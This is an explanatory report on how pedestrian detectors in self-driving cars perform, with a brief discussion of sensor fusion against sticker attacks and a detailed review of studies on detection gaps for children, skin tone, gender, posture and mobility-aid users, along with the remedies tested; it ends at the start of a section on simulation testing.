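A car with several sensors can check them against each other. A printed T-shirt doesn't change the shape that lidar measures, so the car may still brake for the person wearing it. Suppose an attack makes the camera miss a person 90% of the time, and the lidar misses the same person 5% of the time for unrelated reasons. A car that brakes when either sensor detects someone would miss the person 4.5% of the time, but it would also brake whenever either sensor gave a false alarm. If the car braked only when both sensors detected someone, an attacker would need to fool only the camera.

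Checking for consistency over time can expose other attacks. A real pedestrian doesn't appear from nowhere in the middle of a lane, so a car can flag an object that does as suspect. *AD²* includes an attack detector that checks for inconsistencies in space and time. Such checks work better against flickering interference than against a poster, which stays in one place and looks much the same from frame to frame.

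### How likely are attacks on real roads?

Researchers draw different lessons from the same evidence. UC Irvine (2025) stressed the "low cost and ease" of sticker attacks when it announced the production-car study. Stickers are cheap, but 28 of the 30 combinations in that study failed. Covering a stop sign with a bin bag can also hide it, from human drivers as well as cars.

Experiments measure how often an attack works once somebody tries it, but not how often people will try. Perception can also fail without an attacker, as it did in Tempe, and even reflective clothing meant to make people more visible can cause a detector to miss them. For most people crossing most streets, these natural failures are probably a greater danger than attacks.

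Attacks are worse than natural failures in one respect, because an attacker chooses the time and place. Natural failures are scattered across many roads, but a single poster can affect every vulnerable car that passes it. If 200 such cars passed a fake speed-limit sign each day and it fooled 97% of them, it would cause 194 errors a day until someone took it down.

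## Are children missed more often than adults?

In most published tests, detectors missed children more often than adults. The largest study tested eight camera detectors, which on average missed 44% of children and 24% of adults. Children's smaller size probably explains much of this gap, although the study did not test that directly. The detectors were all public research models that examined one image at a time, so we can't infer from their miss rates how often a commercial car would fail to detect a child.

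### The largest test

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023; not the team that made CODA) used 8,311 images from four collections of street scenes filmed from vehicles. The final version, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), revised many of the figures, including the skin-tone figures behind the original title. The average gap between children and adults barely changed, from 19.7 to 20.1 percentage points.

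The collections had no age labels, so two annotators independently marked each pedestrian as a child or an adult, judging by appearance. A third person helped settle disagreements. The annotators labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. Their agreement on age, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.83 and 0.93, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

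| Dataset | Time of day | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | Day | 233 | 4,568 |
| EuroCity-Day | Day | 100 | 4,498 |
| EuroCity-Night | Night | 68 | 4,165 |
| BDD100K | Day and night | 190 | 6,293 |
| Total | | 591 | 19,524 |

Four of the detectors find many kinds of object (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN), and four specialise in pedestrians (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet). All eight date from before 2022. The researchers used them without retraining them, and counted a person as detected when the IoU was above 0.5. The detectors only had to find a person, so they were not penalised for failing to tell a child from an adult. In this respect the test was easier than the nuScenes test described earlier, which scores "child" as a separate class.

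In the final version, the detectors missed an average of 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults, by 13 to 30 percentage points. In the 2023 version, children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and 30 of those differences were statistically significant.

### Percentage points and ratios

Li and colleagues measured the gap with the equal opportunity difference, which compares the two groups' detection rates:

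equal opportunity difference = children's detection rate − adults' detection rate = adults' miss rate − children's miss rate

For the averages, this is 56.11% − 76.25%, or −20.14 percentage points. The minus sign means the detectors did worse on children. Some papers, such as *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, subtract in the opposite order, so the meaning of the sign depends on each paper's definition.

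A ratio of the two miss rates can give a very different impression:

| Detector | Children missed | Adults missed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 26.06% | 5.24% | 20.8 points | 5.0 |
| PRNet | 61.25% | 44.69% | 16.6 points | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 43.89% | 23.75% | 20.1 points | 1.8 |

The gap measures extra misses. For every 100 children, Faster R-CNN missed about 21 more than it would have at the adult rate, and PRNet missed about 17 more. The ratio measures relative risk. A child was five times as likely to be missed as an adult with Faster R-CNN, and 1.4 times as likely with PRNet. PRNet missed more than twice as many children as Faster R-CNN despite its lower ratio.

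Comparing detection rates instead of miss rates makes PRNet the less fair of the two detectors. Children's detection rate was 70% of adults' with PRNet and 78% with Faster R-CNN. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), a press release about the first version of the study, said that detection accuracy was "almost 20% higher" for adults. The difference was almost 20 percentage points, which means the adult detection rate was 37% higher than the children's.

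A gap can also shrink because a detector gets worse for everyone, which doesn't make it safer. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested the DETR detector in a driving simulator. The largest difference in recall between body sizes fell from 9.5 points in clear air to 5.0 in the thickest fog, while detection generally got worse.

The confidence threshold affects these comparisons too. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased ALFNet's overall miss rate from 7% to 61%, but Cascade R-CNN's only from 1% to 11%. Differences between detectors at a single threshold are therefore partly due to how high each detector's confidence scores tend to be. Also, as the threshold rises and the miss rates for children and adults both approach 100%, the ratio between them falls towards 1.

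### Are 591 children enough?

They are enough to establish a gap in these images, but not to say much about night or rain. A rough 95% margin of error for a miss rate p, measured on n people, is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Faster R-CNN missed 154 of the 591 children, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.2606 × 0.7394 ÷ 591), or about 3.5 points. The same approach gives these 95% confidence intervals:

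| Detector | Children missed | Adults missed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 22.5% to 29.6% | 4.9% to 5.6% | 17.3 to 24.4 points | 4.3 to 5.8 |
| PRNet | 57.3% to 65.2% | 44.0% to 45.4% | 12.6 to 20.5 points | 1.3 to 1.5 |

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the children, because there are 33 adults for each child. The formula also assumes that the children are independent of one another, but children in the same photograph share its lighting and often stand together, so the true intervals are probably wider. Even if the 591 children gave only as much information as half that number of independent children, the margin of error on Faster R-CNN's gap would rise to about 5 points, far less than the 21-point gap itself.

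The night-time results are based on far fewer children. Li and colleagues' 2023 percentages for children at night all match a whole number of children out of 71. For example, PRNet's 92.96% is 66 ÷ 71, and MGAN's 69.01% is 49 ÷ 71. This fits the dataset counts, since EuroCity-Night alone has 68 children.

With 71 children, the margin of error on MGAN's miss rate is about 11 points. The 2023 version reported that the average gap grew from 22 points by day to 27 at night, but a change of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Averaging over eight detectors doesn't help much, because they were all tested on the same 71 children.

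The rain results are weaker still, because their percentages are consistent with a sample of only 20 children. The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3 points). In rain, the gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four pedestrian detectors. Li and colleagues suggested that rain might reduce bias, but the gap probably lost significance because there were so few children.

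Li and colleagues also worried that the imbalance between adults and children might have distorted their results. They kept all the children, randomly removed between 20% and 80% of the adults, and found similar gaps each time. This was likely, since a random sample of adults should have about the same miss rate as the full group. This test can't show whether these 591 children are typical, or whether the detectors would do better if trained on more children.

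### How much does body size explain?

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. Children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and missed pedestrians had smaller boxes than detected ones. Size is therefore a plausible cause, but they did not compare children with adults whose boxes were the same height, or who stood at the same distance.

An invented example shows how far size could go on its own. Suppose a detector's miss rate depends only on the height of a person's box, so it treats a child and an adult of equal height in the image identically:

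| Height of box | Miss rate | Share of children | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 80 pixels | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 80 to 160 pixels | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Over 160 pixels | 5% | 10% | 30% |

The detector would miss 42.5% of the children and 25.5% of the adults, a gap of 17 percentage points. To find out whether real detectors behave like this, researchers would need to compare children with adults within each row. Size would explain the gap if it vanished there, but if it persisted, something else would be contributing, such as children's proportions or movements, or a shortage of children in the training data.

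Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested detectors only on people who were near the camera and mostly unobstructed, partly to separate the effect of age from the effect of appearing small in the image. The detectors still missed children more often than adults. But children are smaller than adults at close range too, so this restriction reduces the effect of size without removing it.

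Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2022), in *Age Should Not Matter*, tested how image size affects the detection of children and adults. Their detector, SSD, resizes every photograph to a fixed size before processing it. They trained it on equal numbers of adults and children and compared inputs 150, 300 and 600 pixels square. Larger inputs lowered the miss rate, and the detector missed children especially often at 150 pixels. This is good evidence that lost detail contributes to the gap between children and adults.

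Kogure and colleagues went further and argued that the number of children in the training data was probably not a cause. They added mirror images of the training children, and in two of three training set-ups the miss rate fell for adults but did not change for children. But a mirrored child has the same clothes, proportions and pose as the original, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of adding photographs of new children. Another of their results is evidence against their argument. When they first trained the detector on a larger collection of people of all ages, its miss rate fell by up to 3.9 points for children but by no more than 0.4 points for adults.

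In the simulator, Pathiraja and colleagues filled the town with a single type of pedestrian for each run and collected about 1,000 images. DETR did worse on child-sized pedestrians, except when they were close to the car. This supports the size explanation, but the researchers appear to have judged distance from the area of each bounding box, and they compared the average confidence of correct detections, which leaves out the people DETR missed.

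Together, these experiments make size the best-supported cause, but none of them can show how much of the 20-point gap in Li and colleagues' results is due to size.

### Why a gap caused by size still matters

A car has to stop for people at a given distance, and at any given distance a child looks smaller than an adult and is harder to detect. A detector that treats children and adults equally when their boxes are the same size may reasonably be described as fair, but it can still miss a child in the road at a distance where it would detect an adult.

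Suppose a detector reliably finds both adults and children once they are 60 pixels tall in the image, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An adult 1.7 metres tall reaches that height at 28 metres from the camera, but a child 1 metre tall reaches it only at 17 metres. The car in the kerb example, travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), needed 19.5 metres to respond and stop, so it could stop for the adult but would hit the child at about 6 m/s (23 km/h).

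The 50-pixel minimum in Li and colleagues' labelling hides some of this problem. With the same camera, the test would include the 1-metre child only within 20 metres, but the adult out to 34 metres. Children between those distances would be left out of the results even when adults beside them were counted, so the gap at equal distances could be larger than the published one.

At higher speeds, a car needs to detect people from farther away, when they appear smaller in the image. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of thermal images for road safety, considers a car travelling at 100 km/h that must detect a pedestrian 50 metres away. A child 1 metre tall would be 16.5 pixels high on one of two thermal sensors and 23.3 on the other. The child would span more pixels on a higher-resolution camera, but would still appear smaller than an adult at the same distance.

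### Why other studies give different answers

Brandão found a much smaller gap than Li and colleagues did. Averaged over 33 detection methods, the miss rate was about 4 percentage points higher for children than for adults, or 1.3 times the adult rate. For the 24 best methods, it was 7 points higher, or 1.4 times the adult rate. All 24 of these methods missed children more often than adults, as did 27 of all 33.

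Most of these methods were older and used hand-designed image features. Only two were deep networks, and their average gap was 11 points. Brandão labelled the photographs himself. They showed urban scenes but were not taken from cars, and only 7% of the 589 people in them were children, or about 41. A single child therefore shifts the children's miss rate by more than 2 points, and the average gap of 4 points amounts to fewer than two children. Brandão tested whether the gap was consistent across methods, and it was (p = 0.043), but testing more methods on the same 41 children can't show that the result applies to other children.

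Kogure and colleagues used the same collection of photographs, with new boxes and age labels. They reported the standard deviation of the adult and child miss rates, which for two groups is half the gap between them. Doubling it gives a gap of about 6 to 9 percentage points with their original pre-training data and 4 to 6 with the larger pre-training collection. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also trained SSD on photographs from the collection they tested it on, which may have made the test easier.

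One dataset seems to show the opposite. *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2024) introduced the BG Vulnerable Pedestrian (BGVP) dataset, which contains 2,000 images, mainly from the internet. It classes people as children, elderly people, people with a visible disability, or "non-vulnerable", which covers everyone else. YOLOX scored 0.564 on children and 0.478 on non-vulnerable pedestrians. Faster R-CNN, whose miss rate in Li and colleagues' test was five times as high for children, scored 0.519 and 0.397.

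These scores are average precision, which counts wrong labels as errors. If a detector found all 100 non-vulnerable adults in a test but labelled 40 of them "elderly", its miss rate, as Li and colleagues define it, would be zero, but its BGVP scores for both classes would fall. Sharma and colleagues found that detectors confused these two classes, since it's hard to judge from a photograph whether someone is over 50. Children are easier to tell apart from other people. Every detector scored highest on people with a disability, perhaps because wheelchairs and walking canes have regular shapes.

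The images also favoured children in other ways:

- Children made up 28% of the labelled people, compared with 3% in Li and colleagues' test, and the detectors trained on images from the same collection.
- The annotators left out people who were too small to identify, so the test excluded many of the distant children whom detectors are most likely to miss.
- The "child" class ran up to age 16 and so included teenagers as tall as adults. Kogure and colleagues stopped at 14, and Brandão at puberty.

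The BGVP scores therefore show that a detector can learn to recognise children when it has plenty of examples and a clear view, but not that a detector in a moving car would miss fewer children than adults. The test set also had only 196 images.

### Newer detectors, lidar and commercial cars

Detectors have improved since 2021, but newer tests provide little evidence about age differences. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested detectors including YOLOv12, released in 2025, on 194,909 pedestrians, almost ten times as many as Li and colleagues used. It reported results by pose and by which parts of the body were hidden, but not by age. When it repeated its comparisons using only people more than 110 pixels tall, the gaps between poses hardly changed. Researchers could run the same check on children if the data had age labels.

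In *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, Aly and ElAarag (2026) trained YOLOv12 on the BGVP images for a system that gives slow pedestrians more time to cross. The detector's overall miss rate was 26%, but that figure combines different groups of people, so it doesn't show whether children are missed more often than adults.

The studies above all used real or simulated cameras. Brandão noted that cars often use lidar as well, and called for research into whether it has the same problem. Some evidence comes from the system, described earlier, that Ma and colleagues built from lidar and camera detectors. It scored far lower on children than on adults, even within 30 metres. But that score is also average precision, so it doesn't show how often a car with both sensors would miss a child entirely.

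A moving car also captures each child in more than one frame, but misses tend to repeat because a child too small to detect in one frame will be almost as small in the next. Aly and ElAarag did not account for this when they simulated their crossing system, and gave each frame an independent 26% chance of a miss.

Car makers rarely publish enough to show whether their systems miss children more often than adults. Two companies can start from the same public design and get different results, because each trains it on its own images, chooses its own threshold and combines it with its own sensors. Any of these choices could narrow or widen the gap. Jie Zhang, one of Li's co-authors, told King's College London that manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" they have the same biases, but that is too confident given these differences.

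It's still reasonable to suspect that children are harder for commercial systems to detect, because a child's smaller body fills fewer camera pixels and reflects fewer lidar pulses than an adult's at the same distance. However, the 20-point gap comes from tests of eight older detectors on 591 children. Calculating the gap for a particular car would require its maker to publish miss rates for children and adults at the same distances, using the sensors and thresholds that the car uses on the road.

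## Do other groups face detection gaps, and what narrows them?

Detectors also miss some other groups more often, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the group. They miss women slightly more often than men at night, and they miss people whose legs are hidden far more often than people in full view. A widely reported gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians almost vanished when the researchers revised their results. For people who use wheelchairs or canes, there is too little data from real roads to measure a gap. Most of the remedies researchers have tested help every group a little, and some widen one gap while narrowing another.

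### Skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) was an early test for detection gaps by skin tone. The researchers used BDD100K, a dataset of street images from New York and the San Francisco area. They sorted pedestrians by the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to predict how easily skin burns, and counted types 1 to 3 as light and types 4 to 6 as dark.

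Skin tone is hard to judge in a small image. In a trial run, the same annotator sometimes labelled the same person differently, so the researchers kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. A box three times as tall as it is wide must be about 173 pixels tall to reach that size. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used in earlier examples, that means an adult within about 10 metres of the camera. A car at 30 mph has to start braking much farther away, so the test gives little evidence about detection at the distances that matter most.

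The test images contained 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people who were large enough. These are the average precision (AP) scores, averaged over eight versions of two detectors trained on COCO:

| Overlap (IoU) required | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 |

The detectors apparently found people in both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around dark-skinned people. A box with an IoU of 0.67 counts as correct in the first row and as an error in the second, but a car with that box would still have detected the person.

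Wilson and colleagues looked for other explanations. Removing partly hidden people left a gap of 12.5 points at the strict overlap, so crowding wasn't the cause. They also retrained one of the detectors on BDD100K, whose boxes, unlike those in the other collection, often include a pedestrian's umbrella or suitcase. This cut its gap from 9.5 points to 6.3. In daylight the gap was 5.5 points, and at night it reversed, although the night images contained only 15 dark-skinned people.

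The biggest weakness is the small sample. The researchers calculated that the dark-skinned group's score could be off by 17 points and the light-skinned group's by 8, which is enough to account for the whole gap. Confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. The same pattern appeared in all eight models, but they were all tested on the same 100 people. The pattern also appeared in the much larger set of training images, which is better evidence.

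### The result that changed

In the first version of their study (see the previous section), released in August 2023, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. The finding was in the title, and news outlets repeated it widely. In the final version, the average gap is 0.44 points in the other direction and is not statistically significant.

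| Detector | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 5.2% | 3.8% | No |
| RetinaNet | 8.3% | 4.4% | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.9% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.2% | 3.0% | Yes |
| ALFNet | 42.6% | 44.0% | No |
| CSP | 61.4% | 64.8% | No |
| MGAN | 52.9% | 54.9% | No |
| PRNet | 59.7% | 59.4% | No |
| Average | 30.2% | 29.7% | No |

In all three significant gaps, detectors miss light-skinned people more often. The gaps are small, between 2 and 4 points, and come from a single image collection, so they are weak evidence that light-skinned pedestrians are in more danger.

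The researchers don't explain the revision in the final version. Both versions used 3,513 skin-tone labels, so a larger sample can't be the reason. A wholesale change of detectors is also unlikely, because the average age gap moved by less than half a point. The remaining explanations are guesses. The cause may be how the researchers matched skin-tone labels to detections, or something that mainly affected BDD100K, the only one of their four collections with those labels. They may also have swapped some models, since they say in the final version that they chose the most accurate pre-trained versions of the four general detectors.

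The revised result fits the earlier study better than the original result did. Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues' training images and counted a person as detected at an IoU above 0.5. Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at that threshold.

Neither study found that dark-skinned people were harder to detect at night. In the final version's night images, detectors missed dark-skinned people 3.2 points less often on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 119 dark-skinned people. Later papers have sometimes misreported this. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* says Wilson and colleagues found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light, but the 2.8-point gap was for all the test images, and the night result was in the opposite direction.

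### Gender

Li and colleagues' annotators labelled 8,805 pedestrians as male and 7,265 as female, judging by appearance. On average, the detectors missed women 1.19 percentage points more often than men, which was not significant. Nearly all of the difference came from the night images:

| | Men missed | Women missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 17.24% | 17.32% | 0.09 points |
| Night | 33.20% | 36.57% | 3.37 points |

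At night, all eight detectors missed women more often than men, and the difference was significant for six of them. YOLOX missed 14.5% of women and 10.0% of men, while MGAN's gap was only 0.2 percentage points.

Li and colleagues don't identify a cause. Women are shorter on average, but if height fully explained the gap, it should also appear by day. Differences in clothing are another possible explanation. Darkness matters much more than gender in these figures, with miss rates about 16 percentage points higher at night than by day for men and 19 points higher for women.

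### Why mobility aids are scarce in driving data

Few pedestrians use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, and the situations that worry engineers most, such as a wheelchair user crossing an unlit road, are rarer still. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *X-World*, point out that a company's test cars may record very few such people however far they drive. Researchers could film volunteers, but that is expensive, and privacy concerns often prevent them from sharing the footage. Many datasets also give all pedestrians the same label, so researchers can't easily check whether detectors found the wheelchair users who do appear.

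In *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for a US disability rights organisation, Moura (2022) warns that collecting detailed records of people's disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Moura also objects to treating disabled people as "edge cases", because developers may then give them less attention from the start.

In an informal test described in the brief, a researcher showed a driving model images of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. The model did not recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the junction, where it would have hit her. The test involved one person and one unnamed model, so it can't show how common the failure is, but it does show why filming a few standard wheelchairs isn't enough.

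### What the mobility-aid datasets show

Three research groups have tried to fill the gap:

| Dataset | Images | Who uses the aids | Where the camera is |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-World, simulated | 72,000 | Computer-generated people | On a car and at pedestrian height |
| X-World, real | 383 | Disabled people in internet videos and photographs | Varies |
| Graz crossing (2023) | 12,186 | 34 able-bodied volunteers | Above a campus crossing |
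| PMMA, Montréal (2026) | Over 28,000 | Graduate students | On a 4-metre pole in a car park |

Zhang and colleagues added 28 wheelchair and cane designs to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They also tested Mask R-CNN, a detector that draws a box around each object and traces its outline. When trained only on the COCO image dataset, it scored 48.8 for ordinary pedestrians in the real images and 22.5 for wheelchair users. It scored 69.0 for people with white canes, but the internet images tended to show them alone and centered.

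Training on simulated wheelchair users helped in simulation, but the detector scored lower on unfamiliar wheelchair designs. After being trained to recognise mobility aids, it scored 38.0 for wheelchair users in simulated towns it had not seen. New weather barely changed this score (37.3), but new wheelchair designs lowered it to 26.0.

These scores count a badly traced outline as an error, so they don't give a miss rate. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users*, separated misses from wrong labels. They trained several sizes of the YOLOv5 detector on their footage from Graz, Austria, and these are the results for the largest:

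| Group | Missed | Detected with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians without aids | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Wheelchair users | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Wheeled-walker users | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Crutch users | 0.9% | 29.0% |
| Cane users | 1.7% | 34.1% |

The detector missed fewer people with mobility aids than without, but it often mislabeled crutch and cane users. These are good results for a group that the same researchers consider especially at risk. People with mobility aids may react more slowly, and Mohr and colleagues expect their smaller silhouettes or unusual postures to make them harder to see. However, the training and test images all came from one crossing, so the detector would probably do worse on an unfamiliar street.

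*PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) found a similar pattern with seven detectors. YOLOX scored 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs and 44.1 for pedestrians without aids, but only 8.8 for cane users. The best score for cane users from any detector was 14.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that a cane is too thin to detect reliably, so the detectors mistake cane users for pedestrians without aids.

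A car that makes this mistake will still treat the cane user as a person, but it may overestimate their ability to avoid it. Someone with a white cane may not see the car coming, and someone leaning on a walking stick may need longer to clear the lane.

These results, together with the high scores for people with a visible disability in the BGVP tests, suggest that detectors can easily recognise wheelchair users once trained on enough examples. The results can't show how often existing cars miss wheelchair users. Neither the Graz nor the Montréal footage contains mobility-aid users filmed from a car, and the volunteers in the footage don't depend on mobility aids, so they may not move as regular users do.

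### Posture and hidden legs

The largest study of differences between pedestrians, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, examines how they stand and what is in front of them. It covers eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset marks the positions of 17 points on each body, such as the eyes, hips and ankles. The researchers wrote rules that convert these positions into labels, so nobody had to judge each person's posture by eye. For example, they counted a person's legs as together if both knees were nearly straight and the legs were close to parallel.

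These are the average gaps at a confidence threshold of 0.25, where the detectors missed 22.5% of people overall:

| Group missed more often | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Legs together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Both arms fairly straight | At least one elbow bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 points |
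| A lower-body joint hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 points |
| An upper-body joint hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 points |
| Part of the head hidden | Same part visible | 4.7 points |

The detectors do worse on people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, and on people with their legs together, who are often waiting at the kerb. These are some of the people it is most important for a car to detect.

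A shortage of examples doesn't explain all of these gaps. About three quarters of the people in the dataset had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. This may be partly because a body with its arms down and legs together makes a plain vertical shape, a little like a post. Of the three views, the one from behind was the rarest but had the lowest miss rate.

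In a sample this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions that doesn't grow with sample size. It averaged 0.16 for legs together and 0.55 for a hidden left ankle. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

The figures for hidden joints are hard to interpret because the study compared one joint at a time without holding the others constant. A parked car that hides someone's ankles usually hides their knees too, so some of the 21.1 points may reflect how much of the person was hidden. The figure for the head has another problem, which is that the dataset counts a joint as hidden even when the person's own body blocks it. Anyone walking away from the camera has hidden eyes, but detectors still find them easily.

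The effect also varied a lot between detectors. Hiding the left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN, which had been trained on several large collections and then tuned for pedestrians. The increase was 32.9 points for the largest version of the newer YOLOv12, which had no special training on pedestrians.

The study didn't report results for children, but a bonnet one metre high hides an adult's legs and nearly all of a small child. Wheelchair users may face a similar problem because the chair covers part of their lower body.

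### A smaller gap or fewer misses?

A detector can have a narrower gap than another and still miss more children, as PRNet's results in the previous section showed. The useful test of a remedy is therefore whether it lowers the miss rate for the group that detectors miss most, and how it affects the miss rate for everyone else.

### More balanced data

Adding examples of a group that is rare in training may not be enough to close its detection gap. In Kogure and colleagues' experiments, a larger pre-training collection lowered children's miss rate by up to 3.9 percentage points, but children were still missed more often than adults after training on equal numbers of each.

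Simulation can supply examples that are hard to film. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same COCO-based detector, then tested each version on real images:

| Training images | Pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Wheelchairs | Canes | Riders | Cars and other four-wheeled vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 9.2 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Real only | 39.0 | 28.2 | 33.7 | 0.7 | 17.6 | 47.6 |
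| Both | 38.5 | 30.3 | 36.1 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 42.9 |

Simulated images were almost useless on their own, but adding them to real ones raised the score for wheelchair users by 2.1 points. The score for riders, who include cyclists, fell by nearly half. That drop may not be typical, because when the researchers started from a detector trained on a different collection, adding simulated images raised the rider score from 0 to 4.0 and the wheelchair-user score by only 0.6 points. The whole collection has just 383 real images, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

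Moura argues that synthetic data should not replace better data about disabled people. The results for unfamiliar wheelchairs support this, because a simulator contains only the equipment and movements its designers thought to include.

### Reweighting

Instead of collecting new images, engineers can make errors on one group count for more during training. Wilson and colleagues multiplied the loss on dark-skinned pedestrians by different weights and trained the detector ten times with each. These are the average scores at the strict overlap of 0.75:

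| Weight on dark-skinned pedestrians | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

A weight of 3 raised both groups' scores. The gap between them hardly changed, and that change is well within the variation between training runs. Still, the dark-skinned group's new score was close to the light-skinned group's original one.

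Oversampling rare classes in nuScenes did increase false alarms, perhaps because "child" and "adult" were separate labels there. Light-skinned and dark-skinned pedestrians share the label "person", so what the network learns from one group can help it recognise the other. This suggests that reweighting children would be less likely to increase false alarms in a detector that only has to find people than in one that also has to tell children from adults.

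### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a detector further on a narrower set of images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tests this on a small version of YOLOv12, using the street images in CityPersons. After fine-tuning, the gap for people with their legs together fell from 12.6 points to 6.8 at a threshold of 0.75, and the effect of hiding the left ankle fell from 32.7 points to 20.9 at a threshold of 0.25.

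But the gap between side and back views grew at both thresholds. The overall miss rates, the gaps and the share of people seen from each direction are enough to work out what happened to each group:

| Threshold | View | Missed before fine-tuning | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Side | 21% | 27% |
| 0.25 | Front | 21% | 23% |
| 0.25 | Back | 17% | 19% |
| 0.75 | Side | 66% | 63% |
| 0.75 | Front | 61% | 56% |
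| 0.75 | Back | 58% | 52% |

Fine-tuning improved detection for everyone at the higher threshold and worsened it for everyone at the lower one. People seen from the side gained least in the first case and lost most in the second. Comparing the two versions at the same threshold isn't entirely fair, because fine-tuning can raise or lower a detector's scores overall. It would be better to set each version's threshold so that both give the same number of false alarms. Even so, an engineer who checked only the gap for leg position would have called the fine-tuning a success and overlooked the worse results for people seen from the side, as they are when crossing the road.

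### Higher resolution

Higher resolution is the most direct way to narrow a detection gap caused by size. In the previous section's example, the detector found an adult at 28 metres but a child only at 17, too late for the car to stop. Doubling the camera's resolution with the same lens doubles both distances, to 57 and 33 metres, so the car can stop for the child as well.

By one measure this makes the detector less fair, because the difference between the two distances has grown from about 12 metres to 23. But no group is worse off, and the child is no longer hit.

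Larger input images lowered miss rates in Kogure and colleagues' tests, and they nearly doubled RetinaNet's score on small objects. But they take more computing time, since doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels to process. If that delays the car's response by a tenth of a second, a car at 30 mph travels another 1.3 metres before it brakes. Higher resolution also can't reveal a child hidden behind a parked car.

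### Better lighting

Li and colleagues suggest brightening images or raising their contrast before the detector processes them, but they didn't test either. Their comparison of day and night gives a rough idea of the most that better lighting could achieve:

| Group | Missed at night | Missed by day | Fewer misses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 63.2% | 41.3% | 22 |
| Adults | 37.7% | 18.8% | 19 |
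| Women | 36.6% | 17.3% | 19 |
| Men | 33.2% | 17.2% | 16 |

Detectors miss a smaller share of every group by day than at night, and the improvement is slightly larger for the groups they miss more often. But the day and night images show different people in different places, so lighting may not explain all of the improvement. The figure for children at night is also based on only about 71 children.

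The case for raising contrast is weaker. Li and colleagues divided their images into three levels of contrast and emphasised that the highest level had the smallest gaps. But the average gap for age was 18.3 points at the lowest level, 21.1 in the middle and 18.1 at the highest, so it did not shrink steadily as contrast rose.

Brightening an image after the camera has taken it can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded, and it amplifies noise along with the pedestrian. Street lamps and headlights add light to the scene itself, and lidar emits its own. Reflective clothing is less dependable, because some production cars have failed to brake for pedestrians wearing it.

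## How are edge cases found in simulation?

Engineers describe a dangerous situation as a set of numbers, run the car's software through it, and use the result to decide which numbers to try next. They can repeat this millions of times without endangering anyone. The failures they find depend on how they choose the cases and whether the simulator produces images for the detector to process. If the simulator gives the software a child's position directly, the test can't show that the detector would have missed the child.

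### One test, step by step

Suppose a child comes out from behind a parked car. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, has a track test like this, in which a child-sized dummy moves at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) points out that standard tests use a limited range of pedestrian speeds. In a simulator, engineers can vary the speed and much else:

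| Parameter | Invented range | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
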